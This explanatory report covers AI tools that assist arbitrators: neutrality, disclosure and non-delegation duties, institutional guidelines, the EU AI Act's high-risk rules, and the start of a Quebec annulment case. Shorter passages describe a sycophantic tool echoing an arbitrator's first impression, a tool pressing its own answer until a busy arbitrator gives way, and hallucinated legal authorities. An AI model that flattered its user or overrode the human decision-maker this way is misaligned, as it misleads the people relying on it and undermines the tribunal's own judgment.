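# AI systems that assist arbitrators: neutrality, disclosure and leaving the judgment to the human

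## Arbitration, AI assistance and the three duties

Arbitration is a private alternative to going to court. The parties to a dispute agree to put it before one or more people they choose, the arbitrators, and to accept the result as binding. Companies use it mainly for cross-border contract disputes, where neither side wants to argue in the other's home courts. The arbitrator or arbitrators in a case form the arbitral tribunal, and their written decision is called the award. Many arbitrators now use artificial intelligence (AI) to research, summarise and draft. The law still expects them to decide the case themselves and to treat both sides alike, and parties increasingly want to know how AI was used.

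### How an arbitration works

An arbitrator has no power over anyone who has not agreed to arbitrate. The agreement is usually a clause in a contract, written long before any dispute, and it often names an institution and its rules. For example, parties who choose the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) accept under its *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026) that the ICC's Court of Arbitration will administer the case. Despite the Court's name, the tribunal decides the dispute.

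National law supplies the rest, and it is similar in many countries because their legislatures worked from the same template. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration in 1985 and amended it in 2006; the standard edition is UNCITRAL (2008). The Model Law has legal force only where a state enacts it, with or without changes. UNCITRAL counts legislation based on or influenced by it in 93 states and 127 jurisdictions, though England and France, both popular places to arbitrate, are not on the list.

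Under the Model Law, the parties decide how many arbitrators to have and how to appoint them. If they do not agree on a number, there are three, and by default each side appoints one and those two choose the third. Arbitrators do not act as advocates for the parties that appointed them, and a party can challenge any arbitrator if there are justifiable doubts about their impartiality or independence. The parties can also choose the procedure, the language, the law that governs their dispute and the seat, which is the legal home of the arbitration. Hearings can take place elsewhere, but the courts of the seat supervise the case. The arbitrators sign a written award and give their reasons, unless the parties have agreed that reasons are not needed.

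The losing side usually cannot appeal on the merits. A court applying the Model Law will not review whether the tribunal read the contract correctly or believed the right witness. Parties can agree on a second arbitral tribunal to hear appeals, which UNCITRAL describes as common in certain commodity trades, and English law allows some appeals on points of law. But in most international cases, nobody will correct an arbitrator's honest misreading of the evidence. This matters a good deal for AI assistance, because a higher court may catch a trial judge's reliance on a bad summary, but in arbitration the arbitrator's own check is often the last one.

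### Setting aside and refusal of enforcement

Courts do keep a narrower control over awards, both at the seat of the arbitration and where the winner seeks enforcement. Suppose a tribunal seated in Vienna orders a manufacturer to pay €2 million, and the manufacturer keeps its money in Singapore and Peru. The manufacturer can ask the Austrian courts to set aside (annul) the award. Under the Model Law, it has three months from receiving the award to do so. Or it can wait until the winner tries to collect in Singapore and ask the court there to refuse enforcement.

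The winner's right to collect abroad comes from the New York Convention, a treaty whose text is in the Centre for International Law's *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958). The treaty has 172 parties, according to the list of *Contracting States* on the Convention's website. Their courts must enforce foreign awards unless one of a closed list of grounds applies. In its guide for judges, the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA) treats this closed list as a key feature of the treaty, along with the rule that the party resisting enforcement bears the burden of proof.

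The consequences of the two routes differ. A refusal in Singapore blocks collection in Singapore and leaves the award standing, so the winner can still try Peru. An annulment in Vienna strikes at the award itself, and it gives courts everywhere else a ground for refusing to enforce. (The Convention's word is "may", so they are not obliged to refuse.)

The grounds are nearly the same on both routes, because the drafters of the Model Law took theirs from the Convention. They include an invalid arbitration agreement, a party's inability to present its case, a decision on matters the parties never submitted, and a tribunal or procedure that departed from what the parties had agreed. A court can also act of its own accord if the law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute or if the award conflicts with public policy, which UNCITRAL says covers serious departures from fundamental notions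 of procedural justice. Neither list mentions AI, so a party who objects to an arbitrator's use of it has to base the objection on one of these grounds. A party in Quebec did so successfully after an arbitrator relied on legal authorities that an AI tool had made up.

### What AI can do for a tribunal

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, sets out a wide range of uses in Ciarb's *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)* (2025), and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives a similar range that ends with drafting parts of the award. Arranged by how near each task comes to the decision, the main ones run roughly like this:

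1. Transcription and translation. The system turns a hearing into text, or a Korean invoice into English.
2. Search. It finds documents in the case file, or past decisions in a database, and the arbitrator reads them.
3. Summary. It condenses pleadings, witness statements and exhibits, and so selects what the arbitrator sees first.
4. Chronology and issue list. It puts events in order and frames the questions the tribunal has to answer.
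5. Testing of arguments. The arbitrator asks for the weak points in a party's case, or for contradictions between two witnesses.
6. Proposed outcome. It indicates who should win, and how much.
7. Draft reasons. It writes the justification, which the arbitrator can edit and sign.

Draft reasons come last because arbitrators often find out through writing that a conclusion cannot be justified. An arbitrator who has to explain why a notice was late may discover while writing that it was on time. Addleshaw Goddard likewise treats drafting as an integral part of deciding rather than clerical work that follows it.

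Institutions are building tools that rank high on this scale. SCC Online's *Trust, but verify* (2026) reports that a speaker at a 2026 conference described work at the Chinese arbitration commission CIETAC on systems that extract the parties' arguments, separate disputed issues from undisputed ones and draft the procedural and factual sections of awards. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator goes further, and a human reviews its output.

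*The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence*, a 2026 Wolters Kluwer blog post, uses a shorter scale that sorts the same tasks into mechanical, generative-assistive and decisional work. Its test is whether the system composes statements that could end up in the award. On this view, arbitrators need not disclose the use of AI for search and translation. They should disclose AI-generated summaries, chronologies and legal memoranda, and check them against the sources, because these contain statements that could end up in the award. Under the post's scale, arbitrators may not use AI to weigh evidence or generate the award's reasoning, even if the parties consent.

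The test is easy to apply, and it rightly depends on the task, not the product's label. But it probably understates the risk of tasks at the bottom of the scale. A search that returns five of the nine relevant letters composes nothing, yet the four missing letters may have been the respondent's best evidence. Ciarb rates searching the file as likely far less risky than having AI decide an issue, which seems right. However, AI tools start selecting material at the second step of the scale, and Ciarb also warns that arbitrators have to consider all of the parties' arguments and exhibits, not a limited selection made by an AI tool.

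### The three duties

Three of an arbitrator's duties have counterparts in how an AI tool behaves: neutrality, disclosure and non-delegation. The tool has no duties itself, and the arbitrator remains answerable for the award. The counterparts are better understood as a specification that an arbitrator could demand of a supplier and a tester could check.

Neutrality for the arbitrator means independence from the parties, an open mind, and equal treatment. Article 18 of the Model Law requires a tribunal to treat the parties with equality and to give each a full opportunity of presenting its case. Courts have had few occasions to work out the details, and *Equal treatment of parties in international commercial arbitration* points to the confidentiality of proceedings and the relative scarcity of annulment cases on this ground. For a tool, neutrality means that its output does not change with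 irrelevant features such as a party's name or nationality, the order of the briefs in the file, or the language in which a witness wrote. A neutral summary need not present both sides as equally strong, so a weak case will still look weak.

An arbitrator's duty of disclosure traditionally concerns conflicts of interest, such as past work for one of the parties. Under the ICC's current rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *The 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules* (2026), arbitrators must resolve any doubt in favour of disclosing, and a disclosure does not by itself establish a lack of independence. Article 24(3) of the Model Law also requires that the parties receive any expert report or evidentiary document on which the tribunal may rely. In the AI setting, disclosure means telling the parties that the arbitrator has used or will use AI, and for what. The law firm Freshfields, in *Principles Guiding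 the Use of AI in Arbitral Proceedings (Part I)* (2026), found that guidelines agree on human responsibility for the decision but differ on whether and how far arbitrators must disclose their use of AI. They differ partly because it is unclear whether an AI memorandum is more like an expert's report or an arbitrator's private notes. The tool can be expected to provide a usable record of the documents it processed, the instructions it received and the text it produced, since without one the arbitrator can disclose little beyond the product's name.

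Non-delegation is the arbitrators' duty to decide the case themselves. The parties chose these arbitrators, who may not pass the decision to anyone or anything else. The rule developed around tribunal secretaries, often younger lawyers, who help with the paperwork. Pinsent Masons reports that the London Court of International Arbitration's rules require the parties to agree expressly to a secretary and to the scope of the work, and forbid arbitrators from delegating any decision-making. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, ICC guidance allows a secretary to prepare notes and memoranda, but the arbitrators must still review the file themselves. The corresponding duty for an AI tool is deference, which means leaving the decision to the arbitrator in fact as well as in form, while still reporting errors and contrary material.

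### How a summary can tilt a case

An invented dispute shows why "in fact as well as in form" is the hard part. A food wholesaler buys a refrigeration unit under a contract that makes the seller liable for defects only if the buyer gives written notice within 14 days of discovering them. The unit fails on 3 March and €400,000 of stock spoils. On 9 March the warehouse manager e-mails the seller to say that the unit keeps cutting out and to ask them to send someone. A technician comes on 11 March and files a visit report. On 28 March the buyer's lawyers send a formal letter of claim. The file runs to 600 pages, and the arbitrator asks an AI tool for a summary.

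A summary might read: "The buyer discovered the defect on 3 March and sent its formal notice on 28 March, eleven days after the contractual deadline. It argues that an earlier e-mail was sufficient."

Another reads: "The buyer reported the defect in writing on 9 March, six days after discovering it, and the seller sent a technician. The seller argues that only the formal letter of 28 March counts."

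Both summaries contain only true statements. An arbitrator who reads the first will look for an excuse for the late notice, while one who reads the second will ask why an e-mail the seller acted on should not count. The choice of summary in effect moves the burden of persuasion from one party to the other before anyone has drafted or recommended anything. Checking either summary against its sources would reveal no mistake, because the bias comes from the order of the facts, the word "formal", and the first version's omission of the technician's visit.

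Lawyers also write slanted summaries, but the arbitrator knows who paid for them and the other side can reply. An AI summary on the arbitrator's own screen has no known author with an interest in the case, and usually neither party sees it. Addleshaw Goddard identifies the underlying danger as arbitrators relying on AI summaries instead of the primary materials. In this case, the summary could easily direct the arbitrator to those materials by stating the real issue (whether the e-mail of 9 March was a written notice) and linking to the e-mail and the visit report, which are perhaps two pages long.

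### Four ways for assistance to go wrong

The slanted summary contains no false statement. Hallucination is the cruder failure. Ciarb defines it as invented information that an AI tool presents as factually correct. The usual example is a non-existent court decision, but an invented contract clause would do as much damage.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what its user seems to believe or want. If the arbitrator had typed "the notice looks late to me, please summarise the facts", a sycophantic model would be more likely to return the first version.

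The other two failures are the human reader's. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, so that the arbitrator never opens the e-mail. Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or draft on a later judgment. If a tool proposes damages of €250,000, an arbitrator who then works through the stock records may settle closer to that figure than one who started from the records alone.

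The combination of sycophancy and automation bias is especially awkward, because the arbitrator's first impression comes back looking like a second opinion.

### Deference and agreement

If an AI tool would agree with the arbitrator whatever the facts were, its agreement gives no information about whether the arbitrator is right, even if the tool seems deferential. Suppose an arbitrator's first impression on a yes-or-no question is right 80% of the time. If the tool always echoes that impression, the arbitrator is still right 80% of the time after consulting it, and is probably more confident. Now suppose the tool reaches its own answer, is also right 80% of the time, and errs independently of the arbitrator. The two will agree in 68% of cases, and the shared answer will be right in about 94% of those (0.64 out of 0.68). In the other 32% they disagree, and each is equally likely to be right.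 Those cases deserve another look at the file, and an arbitrator using an echoing tool would not know which they were.

The numbers are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that the person and the model err independently, since the same misleading document can fool both. Correlated errors would shrink the benefit, but the echoing tool adds nothing under any assumption.

A tool can also fail in the other direction, by pressing its own answer until a busy arbitrator gives way. In the refrigeration case, if the arbitrator wrote in a note that the notice was late, a deferential tool would cite the e-mail of 9 March and the technician's report and explain in a line or two why they might matter. If the arbitrator read both, decided that the contract required a formal letter, and asked for a paragraph to that effect, the tool would draft it as instructed and include a fair account of the buyer's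 argument about the e-mail.

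## What institutional guidelines and the EU AI Act require

Whether an arbitrator may use an AI tool to draft text, and whether they should tell the parties, depends on which AI rules or guidelines apply to the case, and often none do. Professional bodies and arbitral institutions have published guidelines since 2024, but nearly all are advisory. The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers some of the tools that arbitrators use, but its main duties for those tools start only in December 2027.

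### The guidelines and their legal force

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) published the first guidelines on AI in arbitration on 30 April 2024, after a six-month comment period described in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From Draft to Published Version*. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm followed in October with its *Guide to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), which applies to cases under its rules. Ciarb issued its guideline in March 2025 and revised it that September. The Vienna International Arbitral Centre published a short note in April 2025 (VIAC, 2025). The Brazilian arbitration centre CAM-CCBC published guidance in July 2025 that requires humans to make all decisions, according to Chambers' *CAM-CCBC Issues Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration*.

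Some of the best-known institutions have been slower to issue guidance on AI. As of April 2026, the ICC and the institutions in London (LCIA), Singapore (SIAC) and Hong Kong (HKIAC) had issued none, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI in Arbitration* (2026). The ICC's new rules, which took effect in June, do not mention AI. CMS's *AI in Arbitration* (2026) reports that the ICC's task force on AI was still gathering information in July, when it launched a survey of current practice. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* suggests that parties in London cases may use Ciarb's text in the meantime.

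The Wolters Kluwer post on the ICC rules argues that they govern AI anyway. Article 46 requires the tribunal to make every effort to ensure that the award is enforceable, and an arbitrator who relies on unchecked AI output puts enforcement at risk. Under Article 37(3), the ICC's Court considers the validity and enforceability of draft awards before the tribunal issues them. This reading is fair and gives arbitrators a good reason to check citations. It is much less helpful for deciding whether to tell the parties about an AI summary, and the post itself describes the ICC's framework as complete but empty.

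A guideline gains force when the parties write it into their contract or the tribunal puts it into a procedural order, which is a written direction on how the case will run. VIAC's note applies where the arbitrators and parties agree to it, and they also have to agree which tools it covers, because VIAC declined to define AI. Mandatory law and any agreement between the parties override the Stockholm guide. An AI clause in an institution's own rules would carry more weight than a guideline, since those rules bind everyone who chooses them. A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* cites Article 16.5 of the 2026 international rules of KCAB, the Korean institution, alongside the guidelines, so institutions may have begun to add such clauses.

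### Agreement on non-delegation

All these texts leave the decision with the arbitrator. Under the Stockholm guide, tribunals cannot delegate the decision or the reasoning behind it to "anyone or anything". The final SVAMC text forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate to an AI tool or to let AI replace their own analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. The August 2023 draft (SVAMC, 2023) had left this second point to the commentary. VIAC extends the rule to any decision that might affect the proceedings, which would include whether to admit a late document. Guidance for judges is similar. Freshfields notes that Canada's Federal Court requires verification of all AI-assisted output and that British guidance cautions judges against relying on AI for legal analysis.

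The texts agree less than they seem to, because they differ on what counts as delegating. Ciarb advises tribunals to avoid delegating tasks such as legal analysis, research and the interpretation of facts "if such use could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Taken literally, this rules out almost all useful help, since research that could not influence a decision would be pointless. Yet Ciarb also accepts that arbitrators may use AI to improve the quality of their decisions, and the same paragraph allows them to use it to process what the parties have submitted. These passages are consistent only if "delegating" means handing over a task without redoing the thinking oneself. This is probably what Ciarb means, since it also advises arbitrators to conduct their own research and treat AI output as support.

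The Stockholm institute is more permissive. It encourages tribunals to disclose when they use AI to apply the law to the facts, so it evidently expects some to use it this way.

None of these texts specifies how much checking is enough. The Stockholm guide's standard is "an appropriate level of review and verification". An arbitrator who spends three hours testing a ten-page AI memorandum can claim to have met it, and so can one who skims the memorandum in ten minutes.

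### Disagreement on disclosure

SVAMC's draft offered two versions of a disclosure rule. Under one, arbitrators should make appropriate disclosure before using AI in any way that others could perceive as delegating part of the decision. The other left open whether they should disclose such use or merely consider doing so. The final text dropped both, and its Guideline 3 provides that disclosure "is not necessary as a general matter". The Kluwer Arbitration Blog post attributes the change to adverse reactions, particularly from larger law firms that were already using AI in their daily work. Those firms were presumably thinking of their own work, where keeping methods from an opponent protects a client. Arbitrators have no client to protect, so the firms' objection is weak evidence about what arbitrators should do.

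One disclosure duty survived in Guideline 7, which bars arbitrators from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

| Text | Binding? | What stays with the arbitrator | Must arbitrators disclose AI use? | Who decides | Penalty for arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMC, final text | Only if the parties, tribunal or institution adopt it | The whole personal mandate, above all the decision | Not generally; yes for AI-generated information from outside the record | Case by case; Guideline 3 names no decision-maker | None |
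| SCC Arbitration Institute | No | The decision and the reasoning | Encouraged for work on facts and law | The tribunal | None |
| Ciarb | Only if adopted | Decision-making powers, and tasks that could influence a decision | Encouraged to consult the parties; required in advance under the template agreement | The parties can block a tool; under the template order, the tribunal decides | None; penalties only for parties |
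| VIAC | Only if the parties and arbitrators agree | Any decision that might affect the proceedings | Optional | The tribunal; the parties may comment if told | None |

Under VIAC's note, arbitrators may tell the parties which AI tool they plan to use and for what purpose. If they do, the parties must have an opportunity to comment. Arbitrators can avoid these comments by not disclosing, so the rule has the side effect of giving a busy tribunal a small reason not to disclose.

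Ciarb's requirements for arbitrators who use AI depend on which of its documents the parties adopt. Under the guideline, arbitrators are to consult the parties about any AI tool and refrain from using it "if the parties disagree", which in practice lets either side block it. The template agreement lets arbitrators use any tool they think appropriate if they disclose it in advance. The template procedural order regulates only "High Risk AI Use", which includes any use that could lead to non-human influence on the award, even if it doesn't increase the risk of annulment. For such a use, the tribunal must give written notice describing the tool and the task. The parties then have 14 days to submit briefs and can ask for a hearing, after which the tribunal has 14 days to confirm in writing that it will go ahead and how it will limit the risks. It can go ahead over a party's objection, but it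 must drop the plan if it misses the deadline.

That procedure could take more than a month, which is a long time to wait for permission for one memorandum. Ciarb also left the lists of high-risk and exempt uses blank, so the parties have to do the hardest part of the classification themselves. The template agreement contains a clause under which the guideline prevails in any conflict. A party that signed the agreement and later objects to the tribunal's tool could therefore argue that it still has a veto. Parties who want the more permissive regime should strike that clause.

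No text in the table sets a penalty for an arbitrator. Ciarb allows a tribunal to draw adverse inferences against a party that hides its AI use, or to make that party pay more of the costs, but provides no equivalent sanctions against the tribunal itself. VIAC disclaims liability for breaches by anyone. An aggrieved party has only the ordinary remedies of challenging the arbitrator during the case or asking a court to set aside the award afterwards.

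### The debate on a general duty to disclose

The case for a general duty to disclose begins with consent. Parties pick an arbitrator for that person's judgment, often after long research into past cases and publications, and they did not pick a language model. This is a good argument for disclosing tools that work on the dispute itself, such as those used to pick out the facts that matter from the case file. It is a weak argument for disclosing everything, because the parties did not pick the arbitrator's legal database or textbooks either, and nobody expects a list of those.

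Advance notice also lets a party object while the tribunal can still act on the objection. The party may know that the tool handles Korean handwriting badly, that its supplier keeps whatever users upload, or that the other side owns part of the supplier. Opponents can answer that a party who wants delay will object to everything. This is a serious problem with Ciarb's veto but a smaller one with VIAC's right to comment, which gets the same information to the tribunal without letting either side block the tool.

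Early disclosure also protects the parties' trust. A party that finds a leftover AI phrase in an award will wonder what else the tool wrote, and an explanation given at that stage looks like an excuse. The disclosure has to be specific to help, because a standard sentence saying that "the tribunal may use AI tools" would soon appear in every first procedural order, and parties would learn to skip it.

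The arguments against disclosure are mostly practical. Arbitrators fear that every disclosure will give the losing party grounds for a challenge. However, under Article 4 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a party generally waives a procedural objection if it knew of the defect and proceeded without objecting. A tribunal that discloses its AI use early is therefore in a stronger position than one whose use comes out after the award. But the waiver covers only rules that the parties were free to change, and disclosure would hardly protect a tribunal that had let a model decide the case.

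A better objection to a duty to disclose all AI use is that it would cover trivial uses. Word processors, e-mail programs and search engines now contain AI, so a complete list would be long and useless. According to Lewis Silkin, SVAMC's guidelines acknowledge that disclosure criteria might be hard to set and might create more problems than they solve. But a duty can depend on the task. England's Civil Justice Council took that approach in a February 2026 consultation on court documents. It provisionally saw no need for a rule on AI-assisted statements of case if a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, it proposed a declaration that AI did not generate the content, and it wanted experts to explain any substantive use of AI.

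The hardest objection to disclosing AI use concerns the secrecy of deliberations. Arbitrators do not have to show the parties their notes or their exchanges with each other, and a prompt can reveal as much as a note. Suppose an arbitrator in the refrigeration case typed, before the hearing, "find the weaknesses in the seller's argument that only a formal letter counts". Either side's lawyers would learn a lot from that prompt, but they might wrongly conclude that the arbitrator had taken a side, since a careful arbitrator tests both positions. SVAMC's final text lists the complete prompt and output among the details that may help others evaluate a tool's work. Disclosing both may be appropriate for a party's expert, but it goes too far for an arbitrator. Disclosing the name of the tool and the task, as VIAC suggests, would let the parties raise most of the useful objections without exposing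 the tribunal's thinking.

A limited duty of disclosure is the better position. Before using a system to work on the facts or law of the dispute, the tribunal would tell the parties which tool it plans to use and what the tool will do, and hear any comments. It would keep its prompts private. This duty combines the scope of the Stockholm guide with the content of VIAC's note. The tribunal could meet it with a paragraph in the first procedural order and perhaps a short letter if plans change.

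### Three tasks under the guidelines

An example makes the guidelines easier to judge. Suppose an arbitrator wants an AI tool to summarise a 300-page record, assess whether an e-mail satisfies a clause requiring "written notice", and polish reasons the arbitrator has already written.

**Summarising the record.** SVAMC's draft listed summaries for internal use among the uses that participants need not disclose. SVAMC asked readers not to rely on the draft, so its examples have no authority, but they fit the final Guideline 3. The Stockholm guide is less clear. It encourages disclosure if the AI is "interpreting" facts, which a summary seems to do by selecting and describing them, but not if the summary only organises documents. Ciarb allows AI to process submitted information but warns against delegating the interpretation of facts, and a summary involves both. Its consultation procedure applies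 to every tool regardless. VIAC permits a summary that facilitates the arbitrator's own analysis and lets the tribunal decide whether to disclose it.

None of the four specifies how much of the 300 pages the arbitrator still has to read. The ICC's guidance on tribunal secretaries requires arbitrators to review the file personally, which would settle the question by analogy, but the ICC wrote that guidance for human assistants.

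The texts diverge most on whether an arbitrator may ask an AI tool for its view on the notice clause. Ciarb advises against delegating legal analysis that could influence the decision, and its template order would very likely treat the request as high-risk. The Stockholm guide allows the request as long as the arbitrator does the reasoning, and it encourages disclosure. VIAC accepts that AI can "provide insights". Under SVAMC's Guideline 7, if the tool's answer relies on a court decision that neither side cited, the arbitrator must tell the parties before using it. The draft made an exception for legal systems that let arbitrators apply law the parties have not raised. If the answer only rearranges arguments already in the briefs, Guideline 7 seems not to apply, even though such an answer may be more persuasive.

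The SVAMC draft covered a similar task. An arbitrator who used AI to score or compare the persuasiveness of the parties' submissions without disclosing it was non-compliant, even after checking the output for accuracy. Under the final text, the same arbitrator could argue that disclosure is unnecessary "as a general matter".

The guidelines also do not distinguish between asking the model before and after forming a view. The order could matter a lot, because an arbitrator who has written down a provisional answer can compare it with the model's, while one who asks first may never find out what they would have thought alone. Ciarb comes closest to addressing this when it warns arbitrators about confirmation bias, but it gives no advice on the order.

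Most of the texts treat using AI to polish reasons the arbitrator has already written as harmless. The SVAMC draft allowed proofreading without disclosure, and the final version's definition of AI excludes ordinary spellcheckers. The Stockholm guide's request for disclosure does not cover editing. Ciarb's consultation rule and template agreement, however, cover any AI tool, including one that only corrects grammar.

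An editing tool can change a finding. If an arbitrator writes "The buyer has not shown that the e-mail was intended as notice" and asks a tool to make the text crisper, it might return "The e-mail was not intended as notice." That replaces a statement about the burden of proof with a finding of fact that the arbitrator never made. A guideline that exempts "editing" needs to limit the exemption to changes that preserve the meaning, and the arbitrator needs to see each change marked.

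### The EU AI Act's high-risk category

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by their potential for harm. It bans a few and allows high-risk systems only under its most demanding requirements. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help a judge or court research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply that law to the case. It also covers systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Under a recital, this extension applies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

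On 19 May 2026 the European Commission issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to explain these categories. The German Arbitration Institute (DIS, 2026) notes that the guidelines are non-binding and that the Commission expected to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The draft lists arbitration by name as a form of alternative dispute resolution, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) discusses what the draft means for arbitration. Because an award binds the parties, arbitration will usually meet the legal-effects condition, while mediation usually will not.

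The draft interprets the category broadly. It reads the "and" between researching and applying the law as "or", so a tool that does either is covered. The tool does not need to recommend a result, as long as it assists in a way relevant to the decision. Addleshaw Goddard explains that having a person review the output does not take a tool out of the category, since the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

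The Commission's examples concern judges, but its draft indicates that they are also relevant to arbitration. The high-risk examples include systems that draft decisions or reasons and systems that find relevant precedents and suggest how they apply to the facts. Transcription, anonymisation and managing large volumes of evidence are not high-risk, even when the system produces a chronology.

Chronologies are a weak point in this scheme. A chronology of the refrigeration dispute that included the formal letter but left out the technician's visit could decide the case, yet the tool that produced it would probably fall outside the high-risk duties. The Wolters Kluwer post says that the EU has drawn the same line as the post's own scale of mechanical, assistive and decisional tasks. The two lines are close, but they differ on chronologies, because the post calls for tribunals to disclose and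 verify those generated by AI.

### The exemption for preparatory work

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk category. An exempt system must pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (quoted in Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?*, 2026). It must also meet one of four conditions listed by Cuatrecasas: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or performs a task preparatory to an assessment. The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly.

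The exemption for preparatory tasks is hard to delimit because, in ordinary speech, everything an arbitrator reads before deciding is preparation, including a memorandum on who should win. An exemption that broad would leave little in the high-risk category. The limit therefore has to come mainly from the test of material influence, under which a summary that replaces the record should not qualify for the exemption merely because it comes early. The Commission's examples of exempt uses are narrower: sorting incoming claims by subject, extracting the parties' names and roles, advanced search, and language editing that leaves the content unchanged.

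A tool is also exempt if it suggests factual questions, for instance by checking a finished draft decision for anything in the file that the judge overlooked. In the refrigeration case, such a tool would check the arbitrator's draft and suggest a question about the technician's visit, as a deferential assistant should. This kind of tool costs less to supply under the Act because its supplier avoids the high-risk duties.

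Of the three tasks above, asking for a view on the notice clause is the clearest candidate for the high-risk category, and light polishing is exempt. The summary could be high-risk or not, depending on whether the tool only groups documents and retrieves passages or also assesses the factual circumstances, which would make it high-risk. Many products do both in answer to the same question. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog post sensibly advises arbitrators to look at what a tool does rather than at its marketing.

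### Duties of providers and deployers

The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. Most fall on the provider. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, govern the data used to build the system, keep technical documentation, make the system log events, and put it through a conformity assessment. Article 14 also requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

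Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor how the system runs, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An arbitration can easily last more than a year, and the losing party may have another three months after receiving the award to seek annulment. An arbitrator who deletes logs after six months may therefore have none left when a court asks what the tool did.

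The Act's disclosure rule is of limited use in arbitration. Article 26 requires deployers to inform natural persons when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them. This could help an employee or consumer, but not two companies in a contract dispute, who would still depend on the tribunal's practice and any guideline they had adopted.

### Whether an arbitrator is a deployer

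The Kluwer Arbitration Blog post on the Act concludes that arbitrators are deployers, because they are natural persons who use AI in a professional activity. Tools used by the parties' lawyers fall outside point 8(a), since the lawyers do not act on behalf of whoever decides the case. An expert appointed by a party also falls outside it, but one appointed by the tribunal is probably covered.

The Commission's draft complicates this reading, which otherwise seems natural, because it applies the category to tools intended for an "ADR body" and gives commercial arbitration institutions as an example. Aceris Law therefore finds it unclear whether the category covers an arbitrator who uses AI independently, particularly in an ad hoc case with no institution.

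Sixteen institutions, including the ICC, the LCIA and the American Arbitration Association's international division, objected to the draft in a letter to the Commission on 23 July 2026 (SCC Arbitration Institute, *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions*, 2026). They argued that institutions administer cases and do not decide them, so the draft risks imposing duties on the wrong actor. They asked the Commission to classify systems as high-risk when they are used by or for the tribunal in deciding the dispute, and to exclude the institutions' administrative systems.

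The institutions are right about who decides, though they have an interest in this result. Their proposal also would not exempt an institution that supplies a tool for drafting awards, since the tribunal would be using that tool to decide. The Wolters Kluwer post reaches a similar position, treating the institution as the provider and the reviewing arbitrator as the deployer. Some institutional decisions are harder to classify. Aceris gives the example of an ICC Court that uses AI to search its earlier decisions and apply their patterns to a challenge against an arbitrator. The Court would not be deciding the dispute itself, but it could be deciding whether that arbitrator stays on the tribunal.

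General chatbots raise another problem because a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, and the supplier may never have intended the chatbot for arbitrators. EAPIL's *Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira on the EU AI Act and Arbitration* (2025) warns that a tool such as ChatGPT may still count as high-risk when someone uses it for legal reasoning. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. On a literal reading, an arbitrator who asks a chatbot about the notice clause could take on a provider's duties, including a conformity assessment that the arbitrator has no means of carrying out. Legislators probably did not want this. The maximum fine is normally €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, but Article 99(6) applies the lower of the two to small businesses, so a sole practitioner would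 risk at most 3% of turnover.

### When and where the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies this law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says it took effect on 27 July. The duties for systems on the Annex III list, including those for dispute resolution, now apply from 2 December 2027, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms in its overview of the rules. An arbitration that starts in late 2026 could easily still be running by then.

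Where the Act applies is less certain than the date. It covers deployers in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if the system's output "is used in the Union". The Commission's draft does not explain how this applies to a tribunal, whose members may live in three countries and sit in a fourth. Suppose three arbitrators based in Singapore use an AI tool to draft an award between a Korean seller and a Brazilian buyer, and the seller later tries to seize the buyer's bank account in Hamburg. On one reading, a German court's use of the award brings the arbitrators under the Act, even if none of them knew about the account when they used the tool.

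## Court decisions on adjudicators who relied on AI or on assistants

In April 2026 a judge in Quebec annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that did not exist. The judge applied Quebec's ordinary grounds for setting aside an award, which resemble the Model Law's, and the old rule that arbitrators must decide cases personally, rather than the arbitration guidelines or the EU's AI Act. Two other courts, in California and Johannesburg, considered similar complaints in 2025 and 2026 but did not find that anyone had used AI. Older decisions on human assistants address many of the same issues and are more permissive than the Quebec ruling might suggest.

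### The Quebec annulment

The ruling is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), or *ARIHQ* for short. Centre de Santé Osman houses adults in care for a Montreal health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. Osman claimed about CAD 1,225,000 for August 2019 to July 2022, when it had beds available but no residents yet. Under a national agreement, a care home had 90 days from an event, or from learning of it, to submit a written notice of disagreement. The authority last refused to pay on 3 November 2021, and the association representing Osman sent its notice on 1 August 2024.

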